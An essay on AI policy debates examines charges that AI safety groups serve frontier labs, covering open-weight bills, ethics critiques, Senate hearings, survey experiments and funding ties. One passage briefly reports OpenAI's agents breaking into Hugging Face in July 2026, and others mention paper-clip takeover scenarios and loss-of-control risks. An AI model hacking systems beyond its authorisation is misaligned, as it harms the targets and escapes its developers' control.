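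Amendments over the following months, while technology companies lobbied heavily, removed most of the problem. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, which excluded downloaded copies. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, became the developer of a new one and took over the duties.

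But below that $10 million line, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor other people's modified versions posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A developer that publishes its weights can't prevent users from removing safeguards the way a closed lab can, so this duty would have been harder for Meta to meet than for Anthropic. It would not have applied to small developers or to any open model then available. Meta's largest, Llama 3.1 405B, had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in training, which was below the bill's compute threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

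SB 53, which California did enact in September 2025, imposes no shutdown duty, requires no permit and doesn't make developers answerable for other people's modifications. All frontier developers must issue a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. Publishing weights counts as a release, so an open developer has to write the same report as a closed one. The framework must explain how the company protects its unreleased weights from theft, but the company remains free to release them. The law is less clear about a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because the original developer's computing power may or may not count towards the small company's total. Even if it does, a company with revenue below the threshold avoids the heaviest duties.

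New York came closer to a restriction. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on large developers releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For open weights, the ban would have raised the same question as SB 1047 about what other people might do to the model after its release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the condition that it be amended to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

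The open-source charge was therefore right about the Center for AI Policy's bill and the first version of SB 1047, and partly right about the final version. It does not apply to SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because neither restricts the publication of model weights.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The charge returned in July 2026 with Anthropic as its target. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which noted how much of the internet runs on open-source software and asked the US government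 to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, even though they offer mostly closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The two late signatures are weak evidence that closed labs welcome open competition, because signing is easy and the press had already reported both companies' absence.

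In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wanted action against chip smuggling and industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

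In the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Techdirt editor Masnick (2026) replied that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". Masnick compared distillation to reading and found it odd that a company that had trained on pirated books would complain about distillation. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, the software developer Iaso (2026) likewise called Amodei's proposals "what amounts to a ban".

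Whether they are right depends on what the test would measure. If it measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, a closed lab can pass with filters on its servers, while an open model fails once the examiner fine-tunes the refusals away. Such a test would exclude capable open models even if the same rules applied to everyone. If it measures what dangerous knowledge the model has, a publisher can pass by leaving that knowledge out of the training data. Amodei's critics have reason to ask which kind of test he means. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

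Howard made a related complaint in a June thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. He said that a lab that wanted to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it, and that Anthropic was doing the opposite. He had raised the same worry about unequal access in 2023, and now directed it at one company.

The critics of 2026 say less about safety groups. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in Blaze Media, claims that a network of overlapping donors and advocates is shaping the debate over open models. He mentions Moskovitz's support for a journalism centre and the public relations firm that sought interviews for Coxon. Neither example concerns open weights, and he names no group that campaigned against them.

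The letter's main backers have interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or hosts a model, so it gains from having many hosts. It also loses sales because of the limits on chip exports to China that Amodei supports. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away, and free models reduce what its rivals can charge. In a Townhall column, Erickson calls Meta the competitor most exposed to regulation, but he also says it made over $60 billion in profit in a year, so it is not a small firm that audits would ruin. By 2026 Chinese companies dominated open-weight AI, and Meta was no longer the main publisher at risk.

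Erickson puts the gap between open and closed models at about four months, without giving a source. The research group Epoch AI estimated an average of about three months in October 2025. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, the leading open models, including Kimi K3, scored 44 to 46 in late September 2026, and the best closed model scored 58. Points don't convert neatly into months, and a model can do well on benchmarks while lagging in practical work. If the gap is only a few months, open models are serious competitors, which gives closed labs a commercial reason to want them restricted. A gap that short would also mean that a dangerous capability which first appears behind a closed lab's safeguards could soon be free to download, and a US law would have little power over a publisher in China.

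## The AI-ethics charge

AI ethics scholars study discrimination, surveillance, working conditions and other effects of systems already in use. They object to what safety laws leave out, unlike accelerationists and open-source advocates, who object to the requirements those laws would impose. The scholars want more regulation of AI companies, and they think talk of extinction has helped the companies avoid it. This is the framing claim, and it can be true even if no safety group takes a lab's money or wants this outcome.

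The argument starts from the idea that a warning can work as advertising. A company that says its product might end the world also tells investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning puts the harm in the future, where nobody can sue over it, and puts more blame on a runaway machine than on the people who built and sold it. Officials turn to lab staff for advice because few outsiders have worked with the most advanced models, and the staff propose tests for dangerous capabilities, which the labs can design and run themselves. Meanwhile, an employer can go on screening job applicants with biased software, a lab can train on copyrighted books without paying, and an army can use AI to choose targets, none of which a test for knowledge of bioweapons would detect.

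The scholars who make the charge have a stake in it too, since they compete with safety groups for grants, press coverage and officials' time.

### The pause letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell described the harms of ever larger language models, including bias and energy use. Leach (2026) writes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that Google ousted Gebru over the paper, although the company said it had accepted her resignation.

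The four women objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that it exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted readers with imagined futures. In their view the harm came from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the internet with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic content and answer for what their products generate. They did not ask for a halt to training, as the safety group had, so on that point the safety group's demand would have cost the companies more.

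Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres developed the criticism in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym stands for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace them to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that the same beliefs inspire the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They also argue that people in this race use the language of safety to escape accountability for harm to marginalised groups.

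Their history helps explain why lab founders and safety researchers so often share vocabulary, friends and donors, as Kwak's idea of cultural capture would predict. But a belief's origins don't show that it is false. The label also covers people who now oppose each other, from investors who want AGI as soon as possible to campaigners who want to ban it.

Gebru and Torres's argument about engineering is stronger. They argue that engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is supposed to do and where people will use it. A system meant to do everything has no such specification, so nobody can properly test it, and researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. If this is right, it counts against evaluators such as METR, whose work assumes that we can learn something about the safety of general-purpose models by testing them. It also implies that nobody should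 build such a system, a conclusion the more radical safety campaigners would welcome.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that studies the power of technology companies, has applied the charge to particular policies. Its 2023 annual report warned that relying on audits could entrench the industry and draw attention away from stronger remedies. "Mind the Gap" (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, argues that the debate about AI and national security has concentrated on whether a model might help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and has neglected the use of such models for military surveillance and targeting. This version of the framing claim is more precise because it identifies the discussion that was displaced and the one that displaced it. The criticism also applies to safety groups,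 many of which have made bioweapons their main example.

By 2025 the AI Now Institute was also disputing the claim that regulation holds back innovation. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack on AI regulation", a complete reversal of US federal policy and a growing reluctance to regulate in the European Union. Warnings of extinction are a reason to regulate, so they are of little use to people who call regulation needless bureaucracy.

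### Research on the safety field and on the companies

Critics often use research about companies as evidence against safety groups. The main study of the safety field itself is "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues in *First Monday* in 2024. They examined how the field produces ideas and recruits members through online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that followers of effective altruism and longtermism and people who study existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a network whose members agree on which problems matter and what counts as knowledge about them.

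In such a network, career advisers direct newcomers towards the problems that the community ranks highest, forums give them common arguments, and prizes reward work that accepts the shared assumptions. Members then take jobs in labs, universities and policy organisations, as Horizon fellows do in Congress. The study therefore supports the suspicion of selective funding and cultural capture more than the claim of control. It is a qualitative account of how the community works and does not measure the community's effect on legislation.

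Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* is about companies. It takes its distinction between avoiding existing rules and shaping future ones from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks used software to reduce the burden of copyright law. Its examples of avoidance are mostly privacy tools. In 2021, for instance, Google told the European Union that privacy-protecting training methods would make it hard to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft AI Act.

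Safety tests help companies to shape future rules. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which the labs make two claims that support each other:

- The tests are rigorous enough to rely on. The labs' safety frameworks promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the lab will add certain safeguards.
- The science of testing is still young, so governments should fund more research and leave the commitments voluntary for now.

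OpenAI called the science "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. In 2024 Amodei wrote that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Labs also help fund research on testing and work with outside evaluators, which makes the arrangement look independent. Yew and Judge compare this to banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the financial crisis. They add that Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that its new safety policy would not "alter current uses of Claude".

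They also criticise techniques in which one AI model supervises another. When a lab presents safety as something machines provide automatically, they argue, it draws attention away from the people who label data and check outputs, often for low pay, and makes it harder to say who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Yew and Judge interpret company documents and offer no quantitative evidence, and they don't claim that the tests or techniques are useless. Their best quotation comes from Amodei, who was writing about SB 1047, a bill that safety groups had sponsored. He cited the immaturity of safety science to argue for softening the bill, so the quotation is not evidence against the safety groups. Both scholars are also affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research centre founded by Stuart Russell, which makes it harder to say that the whole field ignores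 the problem.

Companies have used AI ethics in the same way. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that companies promoted "ethical AI" and voluntary principles after the technology scandals of 2018 to avoid strict rules. If companies have drawn on both fields for self-regulation, the cause is unlikely to be specific to worries about extinction.

Birhane and colleagues' count of capture tactics also concerns companies and governments, and their taxonomy has no category for safety groups. A quarter of the articles they coded came from a collection of stories about capture that researchers had shared in a private forum. These articles contained about 3.2 instances each, compared with about 2.3 in the Reuters reports, which were published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The total also depends heavily on judgement.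 Two people coded each article separately, chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the coders most often found companies disregarding or stretching existing law on antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour. Ethics scholars say these subjects get too little attention, so the finding supports their view of what the companies are doing. The study gives less support to their view of how the companies do it. About half of the articles contained a justification for capture, but extinction was not among the 11 kinds the team identified, even though one sampling period included the British summit of November 2023, where catastrophic risk was high on the agenda. This absence isn't conclusive, because the coders had a separate category, "ethics washing", for companies that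 pose as guardians of safety while doing little about it.

Their survey of earlier research also bears on the claim that alarm makes lab staff the natural experts. In an analysis of 1,000 media articles about AI, journalists quoted people from companies far more than anyone else, and nobody from civil society was among the 25 most quoted. Safety non-profits are part of civil society, so they did not share in whatever authority the coverage gave the labs.

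### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in those two years, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped transcript passages by theme to find ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators repeated. Three stood out: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

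She found that senators tended to drop the qualifications. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Leach argues that promises this large make present harms look acceptable in exchange.

The themes she identified are about promise and rivalry, not extinction, and in one respect they worked against the safety camp. Two of the witnesses, Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had signed the pause letter, and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He still dismissed a pause because the industry was in a "gold rush" and nobody would stop. But Russell also gave the critics an example of a warning that doubles as advertising when he told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14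 quadrillion.

Leach's evidence has weaknesses. She presents representative quotations without saying how often each theme occurred. She also writes that ten of the sixteen participants came from industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight as solely from the technology industry. Just two, Altman and Amodei, were running frontier labs at the time.

Two of the subcommittee's six hearings were entirely about present concerns, one about journalism and the other about election deepfakes. Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", testified at the last of the six. No trade union or civil rights organisation appeared at any of them, although both represent people whom AI systems already affect. So the subcommittee did consider present harms, but it heard about them mostly from executives, academics and media companies.

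### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk, quotes the editorial and objects that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to pay some attention to the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show whether people who do so pay less attention to everything else.

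*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this directly in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns.

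The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. If extinction talk distracted people from those harms, that concern should have fallen. Across the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the study, so sympathy for the safety groups is unlikely to have produced the result.

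On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about extinction, the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments don't support a claim that strong. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

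The difference matters because a survey respondent can say they are very worried about both extinction and discrimination, while a legislative committee has limited hearing days and staff, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on one problem can't spend it on another. Public opinion could therefore stay the same while institutions changed their priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise argues that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Alarm could also increase the total time legislators give to AI, so that both kinds of bill benefit.

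California's record doesn't fit the claim that attention to catastrophic risk simply displaces attention to present harms. The legislature passed bills on both in 2024 and again in 2025. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, and signed a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In 2025 he signed SB 53, another bill on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots, but he vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. That last veto left workers without a protection that ethics scholars want, but business groups had lobbied against the bill, and their opposition explains its failure at least as well as a preoccupation with catastrophe does.

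The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with part of the AI Act, is a better example for the critics. Birhane and colleagues report that its drafters, working with industry, weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. Companies that sign the final version must still assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The framing claim predicts this pattern, but it is less clear that concern about catastrophe caused it, because companies had reason to resist human rights duties anyway. Birhane and colleagues do not accuse safety groups of asking for weaker protections.

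Safety campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy organisations and a campaign agency, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, based on earlier evidence and a test of messages with 1,063 people. This advice may be out of date, because public concern about AI surged in September 2026, after the paper was published. But a group that followed it would give present harms more publicity.

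### The labs' warnings of September 2026

The charge returned when Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were becoming dangerous and called for outside testing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's work on geopolitics, told the Associated Press that people were again discussing existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her main example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. The story, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, listed the environmental effects of data centres, mass surveillance and uncontrolled hacking by AI agents as other subjects the labs might prefer to avoid.

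Military targeting and data centres on that list still fit the original complaint, but hacking fits it less well. Safety groups had warned for years that AI agents might act outside their developers' control, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A risk that once seemed hypothetical became a present harm, so on hacking the two camps now want officials to look at the same events.

Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models that companies submit voluntarily, questioned the remedy. He said the labs wanted to set the terms of the audits and choose the auditors, rather than get more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. He also doubted whether evaluators inside a lab would get enough access without losing their independence. Stosz now works for Transluce, which might do such work itself. Anthropic replied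 that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because it costs the company money, but the company also decides when to end it.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, saw "a wall or a moat" in the same offer of audits. He expected the leading labs to present themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers, and so to hold back smaller competitors. An accelerationist sees the audits as a barrier to start-ups and wants less regulation, while an ethics scholar sees them as a substitute for law and wants more. If Congress made the audits compulsory, it would partly answer the ethics scholar's complaint but strengthen the accelerationist's. The two charges can't both be fully true, because an audit that requires almost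 nothing of a lab is unlikely to ruin a start-up, unless investors and customers come to treat the certificate itself as essential.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and advised Coxon before his resignation, was just as suspicious of the labs. He said their talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it for something good. Shoker objected that the warnings left out weapons already in use, while Kokotajlo, who shares the labs' stated fear of catastrophe, thought they were taking the place of action to prevent it.

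## The safety groups' defence and the criticism from their own side

The labs can't have invented the fear of advanced AI as a sales pitch, because the fear is older than they are. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that turned the whole Earth into paper clip factories because making paper clips was its only goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a research institute on the problem in 2000, argued in 2008 that such a machine could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. DeepMind started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

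The dates don't show whose interests the groups serve today, because the same warnings helped to start the labs. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before he co-founded OpenAI. Labs and safety groups recruited from one small circle, and some married couples have one partner in each. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disclosed in *We're not ready* (2023) that he was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. At the time he was helping to persuade labs to adopt voluntary safety policies, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic. Amodei later told *Wired* that effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists connections like these to argue that the company plays down its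 ties to the movement.

Advocates also argue that officials need outside help. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Large companies can hire former staffers to explain their views, so without non-profits, Congress hears mainly from companies. The Center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. By its own account, offices accepted its edits to draft bills in three cases, including edits to give a safety office more power and safety officials financial independence.

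This is a good argument for outside expertise, but not for taking so much of it from one tradition. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the grant-maker's roots in effective altruism put it "years ahead of the curve" on AI safety, which helps explain why its grantees were ready when officials began asking questions. In *The flood*, which calls for a wider range of groups, Leicht complains that Washington has only a handful of safety advocacy organisations, "largely monopolised by a narrow strand of tactical thinking", and that they have every incentive to protect their position.

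The groups can fairly say that they can agree with a company without serving it, just as fire brigades agree with insurers that warehouses need sprinklers. Encode helped to organise the July letter, which OpenAI endorsed and says it helped to word, but Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, led Encode's scrutiny of OpenAI's non-profit restructuring. That scrutiny is evidence of independence from OpenAI, but not from Anthropic, given Tallinn's stake in Anthropic.

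Finally, the groups point to the opposition their bills have met. When Democratic members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in 2024, Encode Justice's *Setting the Record Straight* replied that the members' arguments "clearly echo talking points that are often presented by industry stakeholders". Several labs lobbied against the groups' bills, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bills benefit the labs.

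But the strength of the opposition to a bill may not reflect what it would cost the labs. abrahamrowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), a post on the same forum, prompted a discussion in which Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked why SB 1047 had been so controversial when "much more onerous" AI bills had attracted little notice. He thought safety advocates had probably made enemies by focusing so heavily on gaining influence. Mike Levine, another participant, replied that any such effort "merely activated and organized opposition that was always latently there", because the industry had always disliked oversight. If Shah is right, the uproar over SB 1047 is weaker evidence of the bill's cost to the labs than the groups suppose.

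### Holly Elmore and the case for a pause

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says the safety movement has mostly played an "inside game", with its members taking jobs at labs, think tanks and government offices. Holly Elmore thinks this has corrupted the movement. She was an organiser in effective altruism for a decade before she founded PauseAI US, which calls for a worldwide halt to frontier model development until it is safe to continue.

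In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post from late 2025, Elmore says that effective altruists mostly reject a pause because they think supporting one would damage their "reputation with and access to industry". She also accuses Open Philanthropy of lying to her. She writes that in 2023 its staff gave her "nonsensical reasons" for not exploring a pause, and she now believes they did so "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

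Advocates also worried about their standing with politicians. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore describes the belief that politicians who heard about the danger would "think you're crazy", and that advocates would then lose any influence over them. In 2023 she decided that the public was ready to hear about the danger, found that her colleagues were less keen, and started organising protests herself. The first, outside a Meta building in San Francisco, was against open-weight models. Elmore is one of the labs' fiercest critics, but on this subject she agrees with the safety groups that open-source advocates accuse of helping the labs.

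Elmore is especially critical of people who take jobs at labs. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher formerly at Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought technology like Anthropic's had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded with one word, "Sellout," according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an introduction to an interview with her.

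Elmore's charge against Open Philanthropy is an inference about motive. She cites no document or witness, and she was asking for donations when she made it. Grant-makers may simply have doubted that a campaign for a pause would work. One reader suggested that the whole dispute comes from more ordinary disagreements about how the public would react to a pause movement, how much useful safety work people can do inside a lab, and how likely catastrophe is. Elmore answered that these questions already rest on effective altruist assumptions, including that safety work requires good relations with the labs.

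Her own group, PauseAI US, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. Tallinn has a large stake in Anthropic, so he has helped to pay for a campaign to stop the main work of a company he partly owns. He may not choose the fund's individual grants, but he almost certainly knows what it supports.

Effective altruists are also less hostile to a pause than Elmore suggests. In a survey of forum users quoted in the replies to her farewell post, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, 13 per cent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause now and 21 per cent wanted one if a particular event or threshold required it. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up development in a safe US lab. Another reader thought these figures missed her point, because she was attacking people who believe that the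 labs may kill everyone but remain friendly with them or work for them. If so, the gap between what people in the movement believe and what its organisations ask for needs explaining.

### How groups might ask for less without being told

Several effective altruists have tried to explain that distance without supposing that anyone gives orders. Their explanation combines access, careers and donations.

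Evaluators can't test an unreleased model unless the lab provides it, and policy researchers learn about a lab's plans by staying on good terms with its staff. A group that demands a halt to the lab's work may lose that access. Elmore says people in the field told her in 2023 that labs might stop cooperating with everyone in it if some campaigners were hostile. A moderate group therefore has a reason to keep its own demands modest and to discourage other groups from making stronger ones.

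An argument about careers circulated among effective altruists in 2024. Many AI safety advocates regard a job on a lab's policy or governance team as a good way to reduce the danger, whereas in most industries a campaigner who joins a company's lobbying office has changed sides. The critics reply that a lab can stay at the frontier only with computing power and money from technology companies and investors, who expect a profit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. If investors have this much power, a lab must behave much the same whether or not its founders care about safety.

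Such a lab won't keep paying a policy team to design laws that reduce its profits. Managers can veto a proposal, but they seldom need to if employees with shares and reputations to protect learn not to write it. Outsiders treat the team's suggestions as expert advice, partly because they know and like its members, but would treat the same suggestions from a bank as lobbying. The critics exempt technical safety research because labs also want reliable products.

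They were particularly worried that legislators would copy the labs' voluntary safety policies into law. Legislators would then be starting from the companies' own draft, and anyone who wanted a stricter rule would have to argue for adding it. This partly happened a year later with SB 53, which requires safety frameworks similar to those several labs had already adopted. But a company can't quietly drop a safety policy once the law requires it.

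The argument about donations dates from 2026, when Anthropic's rising value made many of its employees rich. Some followers of effective altruism had joined AI labs because the movement made AI safety a priority, and they plan to give away much of the money from their shares through advisers and funds that the movement built. Some of it will probably go to groups that evaluate Anthropic or propose laws to regulate it. Employees may sincerely prefer funding research that the company can use over funding campaigns to close it down. If enough of them do, the research groups will grow faster than the campaign groups, even if no donor asks for a favour and no group changes its views.

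Supporters of this argument compare the safety groups to an institute that tests a drug company's products with that company's funding. They say the arrangement is faulty even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute would find it hard to announce that a drug had failed. By this standard, a group is compromised as soon as it depends on such funding. That is a sensible rule for designing institutions, but it can't show that any particular group has withheld criticism.

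The money could also affect groups before it arrives. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* warns that a fall in Anthropic's valuation could wipe out the expected donations, or that employees could spend the money on themselves. Yet abrahamrowe wrote in May 2026 that many acquaintances were already spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. The post also describes offers of highly paid jobs with no clear benefit to the world, and daily pressure to move to San Francisco to be closer to power. This is one person's impression, but abrahamrowe was leaving a job to start a charity and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

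In the discussion that followed, Ben West said he knew of few convincing cases in which money had changed anyone's views on safety. He said the people he knew who worked on training models at labs had been comfortable with that work from the start. Another participant, calebp, replied that clever people corrupted by money would still offer thoughtful reasons that were hard to dismiss, so West might never detect them by his standard of proof. Both may be right, because selective hiring and funding can move the field towards the labs without corrupting anybody.

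The argument about donations does come with predictions for the next five years:

- Money derived from Anthropic shares will provide more than 40 per cent of the funding of AI safety non-profits.
- Groups that recommend binding limits on frontier development will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from government or from outside the industry.

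The argument fails if most of the field's money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. This could happen now that government institutes and older foundations such as MacArthur and Hewlett have begun to fund work on AI.

Some of the movement's critics object more to secrecy than to any particular proposal. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* complains that Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and passes money to political committees, has publicly disclosed only one donor, Anthropic. Voters can't judge how much influence a lab has over such a group if they don't know who else funds it.

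### Too strong or too weak

Accelerationists and the movement's internal critics both distrust Anthropic's money, but they expect it to have opposite effects. If accelerationists are right, the groups would exaggerate the danger and demand rules so costly that only large labs could survive them. If Elmore is right, the groups would ask for much less than their own view of the danger implies. Although they fear human extinction, they would settle for a law like SB 53, which makes a company publish a safety plan and fines it up to $1 million for a violation.

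The Center for AI Policy fits neither account neatly. It proposed the strict licensing system that accelerationists fear, and it closed in 2025 for lack of money. If donors wanted such rules to protect the labs, they would presumably have kept it open. Its closure fits Elmore's account better, but there are other explanations. A former staff member acknowledges that it hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding employees over disagreements about its direction. He also thinks that donors set too high a standard for advocacy, partly because a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue. US tax law also discourages funding groups that mainly lobby, since donations to them are not deductible. And the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the Center more than once, despite Tallinn's stake in Anthropic.

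The best reply to Elmore is that moderate proposals may be the ones that can pass. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53 a year later, and New York's RAISE Act became law only on condition that it lose its ban on dangerous releases. In both states the groups had first supported stronger terms, which one would not expect from people who had already learned to hold back. The survey of forum users also fits this explanation, since someone can want a pause but work for a disclosure law because a pause has no chance of passing.

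Elmore would answer that which laws can pass depends partly on what people ask for. A campaign for a pause can make a licensing law look moderate, even if the pause never happens. Her critics can reply that an unpopular demand may discredit everyone associated with it. By September 2026 voters were much more worried about AI, and Senator Sanders had announced a bill that included a pause. Groups that had kept quiet about a pause only because it sounded absurd in Congress therefore had less reason to stay quiet.

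## Who funds the groups and what the funders own

The best-known evidence for the control claim is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023), which traced the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks to Open Philanthropy. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created a year earlier. A 1970 federal law lets a non-profit pay people who work in a government office, so the office gets a specialist at no cost.

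Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three colleagues for AI bills, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description goes too far, because the money came from a philanthropist, not a lab. His rule is still sensible, and applying it doesn't require proof that any fellow did something wrong. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts with Open Philanthropy money would push for licences that only a few companies could obtain. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author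 of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried more about Congress's short attention span. He thought that if Congress was going to legislate on AI only once, a debate about extinction would use up the chance.

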